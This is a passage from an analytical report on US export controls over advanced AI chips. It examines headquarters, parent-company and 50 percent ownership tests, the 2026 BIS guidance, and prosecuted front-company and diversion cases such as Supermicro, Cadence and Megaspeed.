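The condition is that the recipient "or" its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, so a foreign company's subsidiary could qualify if its own headquarters are there. If a Chinese group owns a subsidiary headquartered in California, the subsidiary seems to meet the condition but gains nothing, because the older rule on Chinese parents still requires a licence. No older rule applies if the parent is a Singapore group. That group would need a licence to bring chips into Malaysia itself, but its Californian subsidiary might be able to do so without one if the seller files reports. BIS may read "headquartered" strictly enough to prevent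 this, and Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "qualifying" recipients, which leaves room for further conditions. But the wording of BIS's own summary gives the subsidiary a reasonable argument that it qualifies.

The policy assumes that American companies are less likely to divert chips. That is plausible for Microsoft, which has a large business to lose. But the exemption, as BIS describes it, treats Microsoft the same as a company founded in Nevada last month, and the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California business, was indicted in October.

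### Three hard cases

The tests give different results depending on the form of a customer's links to China. The three cases here are a Delaware company with a parent in Beijing, a Californian start-up in which Chinese funds hold minority stakes, and a group of visiting Chinese researchers using an American university's account. In the table, everyone is assumed to tell the truth, and each rental is for 1,000 H100s, which is above the threshold in § 744.24.

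| Test | Delaware company with Beijing parent | Start-up with Chinese investors | Visiting researchers at a US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| US person under Executive Order 13984 | Yes | Yes | Yes, while they are in the country |
| Buying chips for a site in Texas | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Receiving chips in Malaysia | Licence needed | Exempt if the seller reports | University exempt if the seller reports |
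| Renting in Virginia | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Renting in Japan | Licence needed | No licence | No licence if the university is the real customer |
| Identity check under the 2024 proposal | Probably, because of its owners | Only if an investor counts as a beneficial owner | Probably none |

A Delaware subsidiary of a Beijing company can fill a building in Texas with Blackwell chips but cannot send one to its own office in Malaysia or London without a licence. This follows from where the law applies, but it does little to serve the purpose of the controls, because engineers at the Beijing parent can log in to the Texas machines and train whatever they could have trained in London. BIS would have a clear violation only if someone shipped the chips out of the country without a licence.

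The start-up passes every test, and in most cases it should. Many American technology companies have some foreign money, and a passive fund with a few per cent has no say over what the company computes. But an investor can have influence without a large stake, through a board seat, a loan or a contract that gives it the finished model. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review some minority investments in companies with sensitive technology, particularly when the investor gets a board seat or access to technical information. It examines the investment when it is made and does not track what computing the company later rents. There is a separate dispute over how large a foreign holding must be before a company counts as foreign.

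The researchers' status depends on where they are. A visiting student in Illinois is a US person under the executive order because the student is located in the country, and stops being one after leaving. Under the EAR, the same student is a foreign person for deemed exports, so the university might need a licence to show the student certain chip designs but not to let the student run programs on a thousand chips. Much university research also falls outside the EAR if the university intends to publish it. The cloud provider's customer is still the American university even when a student logs in from Beijing during the summer.

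If the visitors' home institute in China pays for the compute and receives the results, the rental in Japan would be "for" an entity headquartered in China, and § 744.24 would apply. The rental in Virginia would still need no licence. The November rule also refers only to companies and entities. An individual has no headquarters, so a rich person renting in their own name would seem to fall outside the rule unless they were acting for a company.

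### Arguments for leaving domestic customers alone

Defenders of the exemption have good reasons, including privacy. Millions of Americans use cloud services for medical records, legal files and ordinary business, and some rent servers to publish anonymously, which the First Amendment protects to a degree. An identity check does not require anyone to read a customer's files, but it does create a store of names and payment details. That is a real drawback, and one reason Executive Order 13984 told Commerce to limit third parties' access to the records.

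A rule requiring cloud providers to record who their large domestic customers are would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records about their customers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, with no chance to object first, but nobody in that case challenged the duty to keep a register. Automatic reports to the government on the AI models Americans train would be harder to defend. The more immediate obstacle is the lack of a statute covering domestic customers, because the emergency powers behind the 2024 proposal require a foreign interest.

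The companies' most direct objection was that complying with the proposal would be expensive, and some predicted that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Checking Americans as well would multiply the number of people to verify, nearly all of them harmless. But exempting US persons saves less than it seems to, because a provider must first determine which customers are US persons. Accepting customers' word lets foreign customers avoid the check by lying, while requiring proof means checking Americans too. BIS recorded that commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some doubted that this would stop skilled hackers.

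Defenders also point out that ordinary law already covers people in the United States. The police can arrest them, courts can order their providers to hand over records, and Commerce has a separate power to block certain technology transactions that involve foreign adversaries. This is a sound reason to worry less about an American customer than about an anonymous one abroad. It is weaker for a company that is American only on paper, because nobody may be available to arrest and a court order to the provider may produce only an email address and a card number. BIS complained in 2024 that hackers dropped one rented server and quickly registered for another before investigators could trace them.

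Intelligence agencies may also prefer that Chinese customers use American servers because, as Tan notes, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American providers about foreigners outside the United States. This argument holds for a Shanghai company that rents under its own name, but it is weaker if the company rents through a Delaware subsidiary with staff in California, since the Act's main programme for collecting from providers is not allowed to target US persons or anyone inside the country. Investigators would generally need an individual court order, and they would have to suspect the subsidiary before they could ask for one.

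## Headquarters, parent companies and the 50 percent ownership test

A company registered in Delaware is a US person, but that matters little when it orders chips for a site abroad. The seller then has to find out where the customer is headquartered and who its ultimate parent company is. The seller must also check what percentage of the customer blacklisted parties own, because sanctions law can extend their restrictions to companies they own. These tests can give different results for the same company, and the company can change some of the results by hiring a lawyer and leasing an office.

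### Four tests and the rules that use them

Under a registration test, a company belongs to the place whose law created it. BIS has good reason not to rely on this test for chips, because it would not count Alibaba or Tencent as Chinese. They run their businesses from Hangzhou and Shenzhen, but both incorporated in the Cayman Islands, a common choice for Chinese companies that want foreign investors.

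A headquarters test solves that problem, and an ultimate-parent test catches the foreign subsidiaries that the headquarters test would miss. The rules require a licence if either the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. An ownership test instead adds up the stakes of particular owners the government has already named, regardless of where anyone has an office.

| Test | What the seller must find out | Rules that use it |
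|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whose law created the company | US-person definitions in Executive Order 13984 and the EAR |
| Headquarters | Where the company has its main office | Licence requirement for advanced chips since November 2023; § 744.24 on remote access; exemption for American buyers in five countries |
| Ultimate parent | Where the company at the top of the chain has its main office | The same three rules, as an alternative to the company's own headquarters |
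| Ownership share | What percentage blacklisted owners hold | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule; BIS's Affiliates Rule, now suspended |

BIS uses the word "headquartered" throughout its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) without explaining what makes an office a headquarters, and the May 2026 guidance does not define the term either. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), which concerned which courts can hear a case, the Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as the place where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities, and said that an office used only for board meetings does not qualify. BIS could use this definition for "headquartered" but is not required to.

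The term "ultimate parent" is just as ambiguous in borderline cases. A company that owns all of another is plainly its parent, but it is much less clear whether a Chinese investor with 40 per cent is a parent when thousands of small shareholders hold the rest. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule should reveal that stake. But the licence requirement depends only on headquarters and the ultimate parent, so a seller who finds the stake may still not know whether it needs a licence.

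### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters and parent tests still applied, so a seller needs a licence to supply, for example, a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent. BIS added on 17 June, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the licence requirement covered servers and other products containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

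BIS issued its guidance on a weekend, which is rare, as *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) notes. It hurried because of an unsigned paper, "The floodgates have quietly opened", which was dated two days earlier and had spread through Washington. The paper argued that Chinese companies could now legally buy the best American chips almost anywhere outside China.

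The argument depends on where the requirement sat in the regulations. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it from § 744.23, a section about particular end users, to § 742.6, where it became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. After May 2025, the old section no longer contained the requirement for those chips, and its new section belonged to a rule that BIS had publicly abandoned.

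BIS responds that it had declined to enforce only what was new in the Diffusion Rule. The requirement for Chinese subsidiaries dated from 2023, and moving it to another section did not make it new. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) also saw the document as more a clarification than a new restriction.

Administration officials disagreed about whether such sales had been legal. In *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, Hawkins reported for Bloomberg that at least some officials thought the May 2025 decisions had made the sales legal until the Sunday notice. Most people understood that BIS would keep enforcing the 2023 restrictions on 45 countries, whoever the customer was, but BIS had said nothing about Chinese customers in the rest of the world. An unnamed BIS official told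 Hawkins that the loophole had never existed and that anyone who shipped without a licence had broken the law.

BIS seems to have the better argument on the text of the regulations. It had promised not to enforce a regulation, not to repeal it, and the licence requirement for these chips stayed in the regulations throughout. The promise may also have been defective. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance appeared just after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had decided that BIS never completed the notifications needed to put its non-enforcement policy into effect.

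The sellers have the better argument on fairness. BIS took a year to say which part of the abandoned Diffusion Rule it still meant to enforce. It then made its position harder to defend by writing in the November 2026 rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", when its position in June was that it had been enforcing one requirement in that rule's text all along. The two statements are compatible if the requirement dates from 2023 and was only moved to a different place in the regulations, but a defence lawyer would read both to a jury. Criminal liability under the export control statute requires a wilful violation, which is hard to prove against a company that shared its reading of the law with people in the government, but civil penalties do not require intent.

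This assessment could change if BIS has told a company in writing that it needed no licence, because that would give at least that company a strong defence. The unsigned paper claimed, without evidence, that BIS did so in an advisory opinion in spring 2026. The BIS official called this false but, when Hawkins asked about other written communications, replied that the agency was reviewing its records. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, then asked BIS to hand over any such letters by 7 August (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

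Warren's main complaint was about a second gap, which involves foundries. These are contract manufacturers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, that make chips to other companies' designs. BIS requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless they have checked the customer. But the presumption only matters if another provision requires a licence, and for most countries that provision was in the Diffusion Rule. BIS also denied that this gap existed. In November it narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption, and Morrison Foerster notes that the ways affected depend on where the chip designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered.

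The guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using existing chips. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define the phrase and thinks it could cover several kinds of company in the business. Operators still have to reconsider their obligations when they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, objected to the allowance in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) and urged Commerce to start withdrawing chips that Chinese firms had bought unlawfully.

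### How many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought

The only published estimate of how many chips were exported in the year before the guidance is very weak. Freifeld and Potkin reported for Reuters that the number was unclear, and that one unnamed source in the chip industry put it in the hundreds of thousands. They gave no breakdown by country, buyer or type of chip. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) gives the same estimate and credits it to one source of the South China Morning Post. This looks like a repeat of the Reuters figure, not independent confirmation.

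Indosat paid around $100 million for 2,304 Blackwell chips in the Jakarta deal, or about $43,000 each including the servers. At that price, 200,000 chips, the lowest number consistent with the claim of "hundreds of thousands", would cost nearly $9 billion. They would make up more than five times the size of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Purchases on that scale are possible in a year when large data centre companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, but that is a lot of hardware for a handful of subsidiaries to buy without a single named transaction becoming public.

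The indirect evidence is inconclusive. Tom's Hardware mentions a 366 per cent rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, and FDD refers to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. But American cloud companies were also building there, other operators were buying chips to rent to Chinese customers (a separate and probably legal business), and smugglers used the same countries. Shipment totals don't show how much each group bought. FDD goes from "unclear exactly how many chips" to claiming "clear evidence" that Chinese military suppliers gained computing power through the breach, but its evidence doesn't support that claim.

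Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought that Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale". Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Nvidia called the loophole "not a live issue for our ecosystem" and told both news agencies that the guidance changed nothing for its own sales. BIS can tell an individual company by letter that it needs a licence. It had sent Nvidia such a letter covering Chinese customers anywhere, but the letter bound only Nvidia. If sales to subsidiaries happened, the sellers were probably server builders, which received no such instruction and account for most sales of the hardware.

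Some sellers clearly believed that the old rule still applied, because they sought licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Alibaba could rent chips throughout the year, so it also had less need to buy them. The true number could be anywhere from close to zero to several hundred thousand, and the places to look for it are BIS's correspondence and the server builders' sales records.

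### How OFAC counts ownership

OFAC's sanctions list names "blocked" persons, whose property Americans must freeze. A blocked person could easily set up a company with a different name, so OFAC's 50 Percent Rule also blocks any company in which blocked persons together own half or more, directly or indirectly, whether or not it is on the list. Two blocked persons with 25 per cent each are enough, even if they have no connection to each other.

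The difficult word is "indirectly". OFAC counts a stake held through another company only if blocked persons own at least half of that other company, and in that case it counts the whole stake. Suppose that a blocked person, X, owns 50 per cent of company A and 10 per cent of company B, and that A owns 40 per cent of B. A is blocked because X owns half of it, so all of A's 40 per cent counts towards B, and X's own 10 per cent brings the total to the threshold:

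40 + 10 = 50 per cent, so B is blocked.

An accountant asking how much of B's profit ultimately belongs to X would multiply along the chain instead. X has half of A's 40 per cent, which is 20, plus 10 held directly:

(0.50 × 40) + 10 = 30 per cent.

OFAC's method makes sense if the concern is who controls a company. Someone who owns half of A can usually stop A from acting against their wishes, and A casts all of its votes in B together. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length. If X is blocked and owns half of A, A owns half of B, and B owns half of C, then A, B and C are all blocked, although X's share of C's profit is only 12.5 per cent.

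If X sells one percentage point of its 50 per cent stake in A, A is no longer blocked and none of A's stake in B is counted.

| X's share of A | OFAC's count for B | X's share by multiplication | Is B blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 + 10 = 50% | 50% | Yes |
| 50% | 40 + 10 = 50% | 30% | Yes |
| 49% | 0 + 10 = 10% | 29.6% | No |

X has given up less than half a percentage point of B's profits, but OFAC's ownership count has fallen by 40 percentage points. X may not have lost any influence either, because a 49 per cent holder will win almost every vote if hundreds of small shareholders own the other 51 per cent of A.

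OFAC bases the automatic rule on ownership and judges control case by case. It can add A to the list by name after finding that X controls it, and it advises Americans to be cautious about such companies in the meantime. X also remains personally blocked, so a cloud provider could not sign a contract with A if X signed for A. But a provider generally does not violate the rule by renting chips to A through A's other managers before OFAC lists A. Reducing X's stake to 49 per cent helps only if somebody unconnected really owns the rest. If nominee shareholders hold shares on paper for someone else, the stated percentages are false.

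The 50 Percent Rule has limited reach for AI chips because OFAC has not blocked most of the Chinese technology companies on BIS's Entity List. A cloud provider must refuse a blocked company's subsidiary, but the rule does not stop it from renting to the subsidiary of a company that is only on the Entity List.

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

On 30 September 2025, BIS adopted almost the same calculation for the Entity List. Under the Affiliates Rule, a company was automatically subject to Entity List restrictions if listed companies owned at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Stakes held by unlisted companies also counted if those companies were restricted because of their ownership. The example with A and B therefore works the same way if X is a listed company.

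The rule applied for about six weeks. On 10 November 2025, BIS suspended it for a year as part of the rare earths arrangement with Beijing, with the restrictions set to return automatically in November 2026. On 9 November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed their return until 10 January 2027. The headline of DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. The two-month postponement suggests that Washington wants to keep the rule available as a bargaining chip.

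While the suspension lasts, BIS's older position applies, under which a legally separate subsidiary isn't subject to the restrictions on its listed parent. A seller should still treat the connection as a warning sign, and it breaks the law if it knows that the subsidiary will pass the goods to the parent. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, a note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a catch-all in the regulations that covers companies acting as agents or fronts for listed ones. In other cases, the parent's listing doesn't require the seller to get a licence.

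The suspension changes little for advanced AI chips when the listed company is Chinese, because a Chinese ultimate parent already triggers a licence requirement outside the United States. It matters more for the ordinary processors, storage and networking equipment that a data centre also needs, much of which a seller can send to an unlisted Chinese company without a licence.

The 50 percent test matters for advanced chips in two situations. In the first, a Chinese company listed by BIS and a Japanese group might each own half of a data centre business headquartered in Osaka. Under the Affiliates Rule, the Chinese half would be enough to restrict the business. Without the rule, the seller has to decide whether a company with two equal owners has an ultimate parent in China, and the May guidance doesn't help with that question. The second situation involves a listed company outside the embargoed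 countries. If BIS lists a reseller in Turkey for diverting goods, the reseller can set up a wholly owned subsidiary next door, and neither the headquarters test nor the destination would require a licence for the new firm's chips.

Even when it is in force, the Affiliates Rule extends restrictions only from a listed company down to the companies it owns. If a reseller is listed but its owner is not, the owner can set up a second company that the rule does not cover, because no listed company owns any of it.

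### Companies that move to Singapore

All of these tests assume that a company's nationality is reasonably stable. Manus, which makes AI agents that browse the web and write reports, had several nationalities within about a year. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In summer 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post report republished by ChinaTechNews.com. In late December, Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

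Chinese authorities opened an investigation shortly afterwards and blocked the deal on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus and its staff off from its internal data systems. In August, Manus announced its return to independence.

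There is no sign that Manus tried to buy restricted chips or that BIS ever considered its status, but its status under the American tests would have changed with its headquarters and owners. Before the move, a seller would have needed a licence to send it advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. After its headquarters moved to Singapore, the licence requirement would have depended on whether it still had a Chinese parent company. Under Meta, its ultimate parent was American. If the November 2026 rule had existed then, Manus would have qualified for the exemption for American buyers in Singapore, a few months after closing its Chinese offices. Since August, its parent's nationality has depended on who took over Meta's shares.

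Beijing was able to undo the sale of Manus, a Singapore company, to an American one, which suggests that moving its headquarters had not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. This matters to anyone who fears that a relocated company would have to obey Chinese officials. But it does not by itself show that Manus was still a Chinese company, because governments often have this kind of power over foreign companies. Britain's competition authority, for example, made Meta sell Giphy, an American firm. Beijing's leverage may have come from staff, technology or assets still in China, any of which a company can reduce over time.

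Manus's layoffs are better evidence of a real move than a new registration would be, because the company had to give something up. A seller could ask for similar evidence, such as where the senior managers live, where the engineers work, and who can replace the directors. None of this appears on a certificate of incorporation, and BIS has not told sellers how to weigh it. This lack of guidance also affects companies that have moved in good faith. If the test is read too strictly, Chinese founders will learn that leaving China gains them nothing with American suppliers, which seems a poor message to send if the United States wants its rivals' engineers to leave.

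### What the tests cost sellers

Exporters could once do much of this work by searching for a customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List, a free government database. When the Affiliates Rule took effect, BIS told them that the database no longer covered every restricted company and that they should check ownership separately. ArentFox Schiff concluded that the agency was apparently done naming affiliates itself. One objection is that this wastes effort, because thousands of sellers would have to research the same Chinese companies that a single government office could research once. Ownership records are also private or out of date in many countries, and a seller that knew a customer had a listed owner but could not determine the size of that owner's stake had to resolve the doubt or apply for a licence.

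BIS's figures leave out most of this burden. In the Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that the suspension would avoid 245 licence applications in the year. At the official estimate of 29.7 minutes per form, that is about 121 hours of work across the American economy. This excludes the time spent checking customers who turn out not to need a licence, who must be the great majority.

Supporters of the ownership test can reply that companies already do this work for OFAC, whose rule uses the same threshold and a similar calculation, and that they can buy ownership data from commercial databases. This is convincing for banks and large exporters, but less so for a small manufacturer of laboratory equipment that has never dealt with a sanctioned country. The Affiliates Rule covered everything subject to the EAR, including cheap parts.

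The cost objection is much weaker for advanced chips. The racks that went to Jakarta cost about $3 million each, enough to justify spending a few days finding out who owns the customer. FDD criticised the May guidance for imposing no new duty on chip producers to make sure their orders were not going to Chinese subsidiaries in other countries. The November rule does require such checks, and Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review their customer checks and contracts accordingly.

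BIS invited comments when it issued the Affiliates Rule, but in both the original suspension and the extension it put off considering them until a later rulemaking. Exporters therefore still have no official answer to their objections, and the rule is due to return on 10 January.

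## Front companies, resellers and what a seller must know

A seller can apply the headquarters and ownership tests only to the company the customer names. A buyer who cannot lawfully get advanced chips can buy them through a company that can, and whether the seller then breaks the law often depends on what the seller knew.

### Owners on paper and owners in fact

A front company hides the real buyer or user of a product. Some fronts also do real business, while others are shell companies with little more than a registration and a bank account. Shells are legal, and people commonly use them to hold a building or a patent. A nominee is a person who holds shares or a directorship on paper and acts on somebody else's instructions. Nominees are often legitimate. For example, Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so local firms supply resident directors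 to foreign owners for a fee.

The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 US statute, defines a company's beneficial owner as anyone, other than a nominee, who exercises substantial control over the company or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. Someone with a 30 per cent stake is therefore a beneficial owner under the Act, but if that person were sanctioned, the stake would not by itself block the company under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule.

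A search of ownership records can expose a nominee only if at least one record is accurate. It cannot detect a front company whose owners give their real names and lie only about where the goods are going.

### The knowledge standard

Part 772 of the EAR defines "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. It includes certainty about a fact and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. A distributor that sees a customer's freight booking to Hong Kong and ships anyway has knowledge under this definition, even if it is not certain where the servers will end up.

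BIS has published a list of red flags that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. They include an order for sophisticated computers from a small bakery, a customer with little business background, a buyer who refuses routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added red flags specific to AI chips, such as a residential address or a data centre that cannot show it has enough electricity.

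If the answers don't resolve the doubt, the seller should hold the order or contact BIS. If there are no red flags, the guidance lets the seller accept what the customer says unless a particular rule requires more. A seller that collects little information will see few red flags. BIS tries to limit this by forbidding "self-blinding", which includes discouraging customers from volunteering where the goods will go.

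In criminal cases, prosecutors can use the related doctrine of wilful blindness. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough, so a sales manager who approves the bakery's order without thinking could cost the company a civil penalty but probably would not go to prison.

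A seller can break the law without knowing it. Shipping an H100 to China without a licence is a violation even if the exporter misread the address, and OFAC can impose civil penalties on companies that did not know they were dealing with a sanctioned customer. But § 744.24, BIS's remote access control, applies only when the shipper has "knowledge" of the data centre's plans. The EAR also forbid anyone to sell an item knowing that the buyer will export it illegally. This rule is one of the few ways export law covers a sale between two American companies, and it matters most when the front company is American.

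### American companies as the buyer

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen, and Cham Li, a Chinese national living in California, owned and controlled Janford Realtor, LLC, of Tampa, Florida, and used it as a front for buying Nvidia chips. The company never took part in a property deal, according to the indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025), citing the indictment, reported that the group found customers in China and then placed orders through Janford and another American company, which prosecutors did not name. Brian Raymond, a US citizen, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama.

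The indictment, which remains unproven, alleges four exports through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China. Agents stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million from China. The authorities arrested all four defendants, including Jing Chen, a Chinese national on a student visa, and prosecutors are seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s.

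If the account is right, the scheme needed very little disguise. A sale from Alabama to Florida needs no licence or identity check, and Janford was American by registration and address. The only warning sign on paper was its name, which suggested an estate agency. An estate agency ordering data centre chips is close to BIS's red-flag example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers, and an honest supplier should have asked about it. But prosecutors accuse Raymond of joining the conspiracy, so the case does not test how much a merely careless supplier would have to notice.

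The quantity was modest. The 400 A100s have a combined TPP of about 2 million, a sixth of the § 744.24 threshold.

Operation Gatekeeper, a larger investigation that became public in December 2025, has already produced convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Department of Justice, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two men who ran companies in Virginia and New York, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) reports. Benlin Yuan, the Canadian chief executive of an IT services company, was charged with conspiring to violate the export laws, and Fanyue Gong, a Chinese national, with conspiring to smuggle goods. Both allegedly worked separately with employees of a logistics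 company in Hong Kong.

Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, reported from the court documents that Hsu and Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina and paid $53 million. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, less than a third of the $160 million in the announcement. Hsu sent the chips through Singapore and Malaysia with false shipping documents. As in Florida, the buyer was a domestic customer when it placed the order and broke the law later, by lying in the export paperwork.

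### A real company and dummy servers

The Supermicro case involves a buyer abroad, and sellers do have to check buyers there. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", which Singh, Freifeld and Nellis identified for Reuters as Supermicro. Liaw was the company's co-founder and a board member, Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker.

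The cover was a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. It allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, with false documents naming it as the end user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell racks, that would be about 12,000 chips.

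Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, and set out some of the same replicas again for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them. An inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers would have found both in order. To detect the switch, an inspector would need to turn servers on or get some signal from the chips themselves.

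Super Micro is not a defendant. It put the two employees on leave, ended its relationship with the contractor and, according to Fox News, stated that the alleged conduct violated its policies. American courts can still attribute an employee's knowledge to the company if the employee was acting within the job and partly for the company's benefit. The alleged scheme brought in sales, but it also deceived the company's compliance staff. Prosecutors have discretion over whom to charge in such cases, and in the Cadence case they charged the company.

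### A false name, a nephew and a chain of resellers

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells software and hardware for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. BIS had put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its supercomputers, which officials linked to simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the university's alias, Central South CAD Center. BIS counted 56 such sales between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45 million.

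Staff in the Chinese office knew that the alias referred to the university, but kept this from the company's export compliance team. In 2015 the office's head of sales told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters and the other name in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". The company still pleaded guilty, and agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. A name search could not have caught this because the alias was on no list. To find the university, someone would have had to ask who worked at the centre, and where.

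The managers of GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, by contrast, knew who was behind the nominee. According to OFAC, they had met the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov in 2016 and secured a $20 million investment from him in an American technology company. Kerimov's nephew acted for him, and the money came through entities that did not carry Kerimov's name. After OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018, GVA kept managing the investment on the nephew's instructions. OFAC demanded documents in 2021, and GVA did not fully comply for more than two years. In June 2025 OFAC fined it about $216 million, the legal maximum.

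OFAC treated the practical relationship as decisive in that case, which did not involve chips. A cloud provider could easily face the same facts if a customer's relative took over the account, a new company appeared on the invoice, and the salespeople kept discussing capacity with the same person as before.

Microsoft's 2023 settlement shows how little a large seller may know about customers that come through resellers. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft and its subsidiaries supplied about $12 million of software and related services to sanctioned parties or to users in places under American embargo, mostly in Russia and Crimea. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations. Under Microsoft's volume licensing programmes, distributors and resellers dealt with the customers, and Microsoft often had no complete or accurate record of who they were.

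Microsoft's screening missed names in Cyrillic and unlisted companies owned by sanctioned parties. In some cases, people at its Russian subsidiary deliberately evaded the checks, for example by ordering under a pseudonym for a customer the company had already rejected. Microsoft found and reported the problem, and paid about $3 million to OFAC and a smaller sum to BIS for related sales.

The penalties differ roughly as the knowledge standard would predict, even though the cases fall under different laws. Microsoft, which disclosed the violations itself, paid OFAC about a quarter of the value of the sales, while Cadence paid about three times the value of its sales. GVA, whose managers knew the facts from the start, received the heaviest penalty.

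### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is harder to classify than any of these because the authorities have charged nobody and its owner on paper is not Chinese. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces the company to 2015, when it registered as 7Road International. According to Tom's Hardware, it was an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm whose backers included state investors. In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, Huang Le Limited took it over and renamed it Megaspeed. The Thai news site Thairath Online reports that Huang Le Limited was a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed.

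In November 2023 all of Megaspeed's shares passed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company. BIS's licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents took effect the same month, though the timing may be a coincidence. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the sole director of both companies, and Thairath Online describes Swiftdata as a shell that Tan owned. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, reported that the company's ultimate beneficial owners may have ties to China, but this falls far short of proving that Tan is a nominee.

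Megaspeed was a new company, but its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. That was about 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwell chips. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that most of the first $2 billion worth came from the American branch of a Chinese company. Megaspeed may also have had Chinese owners.

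Reuters then obtained internal records covering 2024 and 2025. Its report, carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), put the recorded contracts at US$13.3 billion (S$16.7 billion, as in the headline). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions as well as chip purchases, among them about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. Some of the same money may be counted more than once.

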